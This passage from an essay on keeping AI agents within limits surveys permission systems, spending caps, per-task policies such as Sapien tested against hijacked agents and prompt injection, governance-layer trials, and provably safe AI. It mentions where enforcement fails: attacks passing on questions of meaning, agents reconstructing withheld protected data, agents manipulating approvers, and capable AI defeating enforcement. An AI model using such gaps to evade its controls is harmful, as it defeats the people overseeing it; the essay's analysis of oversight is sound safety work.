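Whether Khlaaf's proposal is practical depends on the number of uses. If a large company has 200 uses for a model and each takes one person two weeks to assess, the work would take one person about eight years, though a team could do it in one. The proposal wouldn't work for an assistant whose users think of new uses every day, unless the company turned down requests outside the approved list. It therefore makes AI safer largely by making it less open-ended, which may well be the right choice for purchasing.

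### Caps, permissions and rules

A domain is only useful if something keeps the agent inside it. The simplest way to do this in software is to withhold access. An agent with no login for the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, whatever it decides to do. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists controls of this kind that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already offer. Most are fixed formats for an agent's tool calls, and some require someone to confirm an action.

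Spending limits are the closest digital counterpart to force limits. *AESP* (2026) describes a protocol that checks each payment request against a per-transaction maximum and running daily, weekly and monthly totals. The totals include money already reserved for other payments, so the agent can't spend the same allowance twice. Requests outside the limits go to review, and a human must authorise any change that widens the agent's permissions.

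Rules can also refer to what an action means. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. With hand-written rules, the system stopped over 90 percent of unsafe code from running, blocked all the hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks, and kept self-driving cars within the law in every test scenario. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, caught 71 percent of the robot hazards and prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios.

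Rules that people write in advance work best for an agent with a fixed job. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, explain in *Sapien* why such rules can't tightly bound a general-purpose agent. A fixed rule has to either allow or forbid sending money, even though doing so is right when the user asks the agent to refund a customer and theft when the user asks it to summarize an inbox.

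The system writes a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. It then writes the policy, which specifies the allowed sequences of tool calls. For a refund, the agent must first read the list of transactions, and may then pay a sender only if both the sender and the amount appear on it. While the agent works, software checks every call against the policy. Most of these checks are ordinary code, though some use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question.

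Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, then tested whether a policy would let through any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Zhou and Zhang recommend this approach of examining what agents could still do as well as what they did. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each method ruled out. The first row shows the range across four models, and the second row covers one model.

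| Test | Attacks | List of permitted tools (%) | Sapien (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, short tasks | 949 | 83–87 | 93–95 |
| Toolathlon, long tasks | 212 | 32 | 65 |

Agents under Sapien were only slightly less useful than unrestricted agents. They completed between one and five fewer of the 97 short tasks and took about a quarter more time on the long tasks.

In each test, more than four-fifths of the attacks that got through depended on a question of meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Code can't answer such questions, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool any language model used to judge them. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" also produces a broad policy, and "run our purchasing" presumably would too. Sapien doesn't decide which payments are large enough to need confirmation, because that depends on how much risk the user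 will accept, which can't be inferred from the request.

Sapien extends limits to open-ended tasks by moving the judgment from design time to the start of each task, when a language model makes it by inferring what the user wants. As with the semantic filter for robot arms, enforcement is mostly mechanical, but a model of human intentions generates the constraint.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, leave that decision to a person. They work at Redpanda Data, a software company that uses a fuller version of their system. The system sits between the agent and a company's databases, where it can block a request, narrow it, or remove confidential fields from the answer. The person responsible for the data sets limits on what any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can tighten those limits but not loosen them.

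The researchers ran 3,621 trials on simulated office software. In the main comparison, the share of trials in which an agent saw protected data, revealed it or completed a forbidden action fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent. The share in which agents fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent, although some of the earlier successes had broken the rules. Safe and useful completions rose by about 20 percentage points. Four answers still contained a protected value that the system had withheld but the agent had reconstructed from other information. The trials didn't cover cumulative limits or a lasting record of human approvals, both of which a purchasing agent would need.

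These systems generally have weaker guarantees than a robot's safety filter. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews many permission systems, some with formal rules, and finds none that proves its enforcement correct. A month later, Millstone and colleagues prove that an agent's own policy can't widen the owner's maximum, but the proof covers only a mathematical model of their system, and they rely on tests to show that the code matches it. They also say that a human remains responsible for choosing the right maximum.

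### Proving that an action is safe

A more ambitious programme tries to replace such tests with proofs that cover the physical world as well as software. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only guaranteed way to keep control of artificial general intelligence is to build it so that it provably meets requirements that people specify. Even an AI that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends.

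Proofs are attractive because they can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. People could then use a brilliant but untrustworthy AI, because the checker would reject any faulty proof, however persuasive. This is a serious answer to the worry that machines will search for ways around a limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the three parts that such a guarantee needs:

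- A world model predicts what the AI's actions will do. For the bakery, it would cover prices, delivery times and the use of flour.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance that the chance of running out of flour in any month is below one in a thousand.
- A verifier proves that the AI's plan meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates a limit on the probability that it won't.

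The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one order a day and an ε of one in a thousand, this comes to 97 percent for a month but 69 percent for a year. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans.

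Some critics doubt that anyone could model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate enough world models must be possible. That may be true, but the model could be hidden in a neural network where nobody can audit it.

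The world model will often have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest defining a set of things people might do and proving that the plan is safe for all of them. Like the assumed walking speed in factories, this avoids predicting what any particular person will do, but the plan has to be more cautious. The bakery needs more storage if the set includes suppliers who take up to 14 days, and no amount of stored flour is enough if it includes suppliers who never deliver.

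### Who writes the specification

The specification contains the value judgments. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should express society's criteria for risk, "ideally" settled by collective deliberation. They rank specifications from none to one that captures everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as never hitting anything, fall in between.

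They acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as settings become more open-ended. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify, for example, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. They reply that nearly every other approach to AI safety also has to formalise its goals, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An AI that must keep the risk of a shortage below one in a thousand has no reason to reduce it further once it gets there, whereas one that must minimise the risk might fill every warehouse in town. This reduces the danger from Goodhart's law, but the threshold could still be poorly chosen.

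The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme launched by ARIA, a British government research agency, and initially led by David Dalrymple. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers a timely international agreement on this less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on tools for formal proof and on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application.

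According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the other reason for the change was that AI had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for funding applicants invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions.

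Verified software has a good record. Ammann describes an American military programme in which verified components, including an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. A firewall handles data in known formats, so its designers can specify exactly what it must let through, but nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for an AI that acts freely among people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents verifiable world models for learning agents as a vision, though it cites partial results, such as models with a measurable error.

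Better AI helps most with finding proofs, which leaves people mainly to check the specifications and assumptions. Ammann says that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and lists how to give the people affected a legitimate say as one of the programme's open problems. Proofs would therefore make systems follow value judgments set in advance much more reliably, but wouldn't help people agree on those judgments.

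### What oversight teaches a system about people

The purchasing agent is also relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's case for AI without human models. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, accepted much of their reasoning but thought the approach would sacrifice too much usefulness. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and people need to give it information to pick out the behaviour they want. Each yes-or-no fact halves the possibilities at best, so 20 facts can narrow a million down to one. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that absorb the most information about what people want, which amounts to understanding people well.

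In a 2021 conversation, Shah first held that how much a system learns about people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback, so a physics system would need to know little about them even if humans trained it. Garrabrant replied that the system may learn little about its trainers if they score only its results, but will learn a good deal about how they think if they also judge its reasoning. Shah agreed. He guessed that such oversight might lead a physics system to learn ten times as much about people, a figure he said he had made up, but add only 1 percent for a sales system, which has to know about people anyway.

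Shah's main objection was that if overseeing a system's reasoning teaches it about people, keeping it ignorant of them means giving up oversight that could make it much safer. Garrabrant thought it would be far easier to check that a system isn't thinking about people than to tell whether it is thinking about how to help them or how to manipulate them. Neither was confident that powerful AI without models of people would work. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore it because he was pessimistic about the alternatives, while Shah preferred to improve oversight. Shah did favour steering AI toward physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. He also warned that a system far more capable than people might start out ignorant of them but learn about them quickly if that helped it get resources.

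The bakery faces a small version of this choice. Calculating when to reorder flour takes almost no knowledge of people and negotiating with a miller takes a lot, so the bakery could use simple software for the calculation and leave the negotiating to an employee. If it wants an agent to do both, the manager has to decide what to review. Scoring only costs and stock levels would teach the agent little about the manager, but might reward it for bullying suppliers. Scoring its explanations would expose some bad methods, but would also teach it which explanations the manager finds convincing.

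It is too late to keep today's agents ignorant of people, because they are built on language models that have learned about people from text. The limits placed on them can still work without models of humans. A fixed spending cap blocks any payment above it, whatever the explanation, whereas a manager who approves exceptions can be talked into one. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits therefore applies much more to approval steps than to fixed caps.

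### Insufficient or useless?

The argument against extending physical safety limits to open-ended AI supports the conclusion that limits fixed in advance can't prevent every harm such an AI might cause. These limits may still be useful, as a seat belt is even though it doesn't protect drivers from fire.

Suppose the bakery caps all new commitments at £2,000 a day, and the manager reviews them once a week. As long as the agent can't change or bypass the cap, it can waste at most £14,000 between reviews, whether it is confused, hijacked or dishonest. Nobody needs to understand the agent to work this out. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a harmless example. A user let a Claude agent buy itself one present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Because of the limit, the user didn't have to decide beforehand what an AI might reasonably want.

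Showing that limits are useless would require a further premise, such as that a capable enough AI will always defeat the enforcement. That would be a strong reason not to rely on limits for such a system, but it is a claim about security and doesn't follow from the difficulty of writing down human values. Engineers can test it and strengthen the enforcement, and ARIA's work on verified software might help them. Millstone and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the platform their system runs on, so their results can't show whether limits would hold against an AI able to attack that platform.

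The further premise could also be that limits make people careless. Khlaaf warns that using safety terms without the rigour behind them creates a false sense of safety, and a manager might stop checking the flour because the payments are capped. This risk is real, but the remedy is to state plainly which harms a limit covers.

The cap doesn't address the peanut risk. An approved list of mills would, until a mill on the list starts processing nuts and mentions it in a footnote to its new price list. A cap set the year before can't detect that change, so either the manager or an AI that knows enough about children and allergies to raise the alarm has to notice the footnote and understand that it matters to a school.
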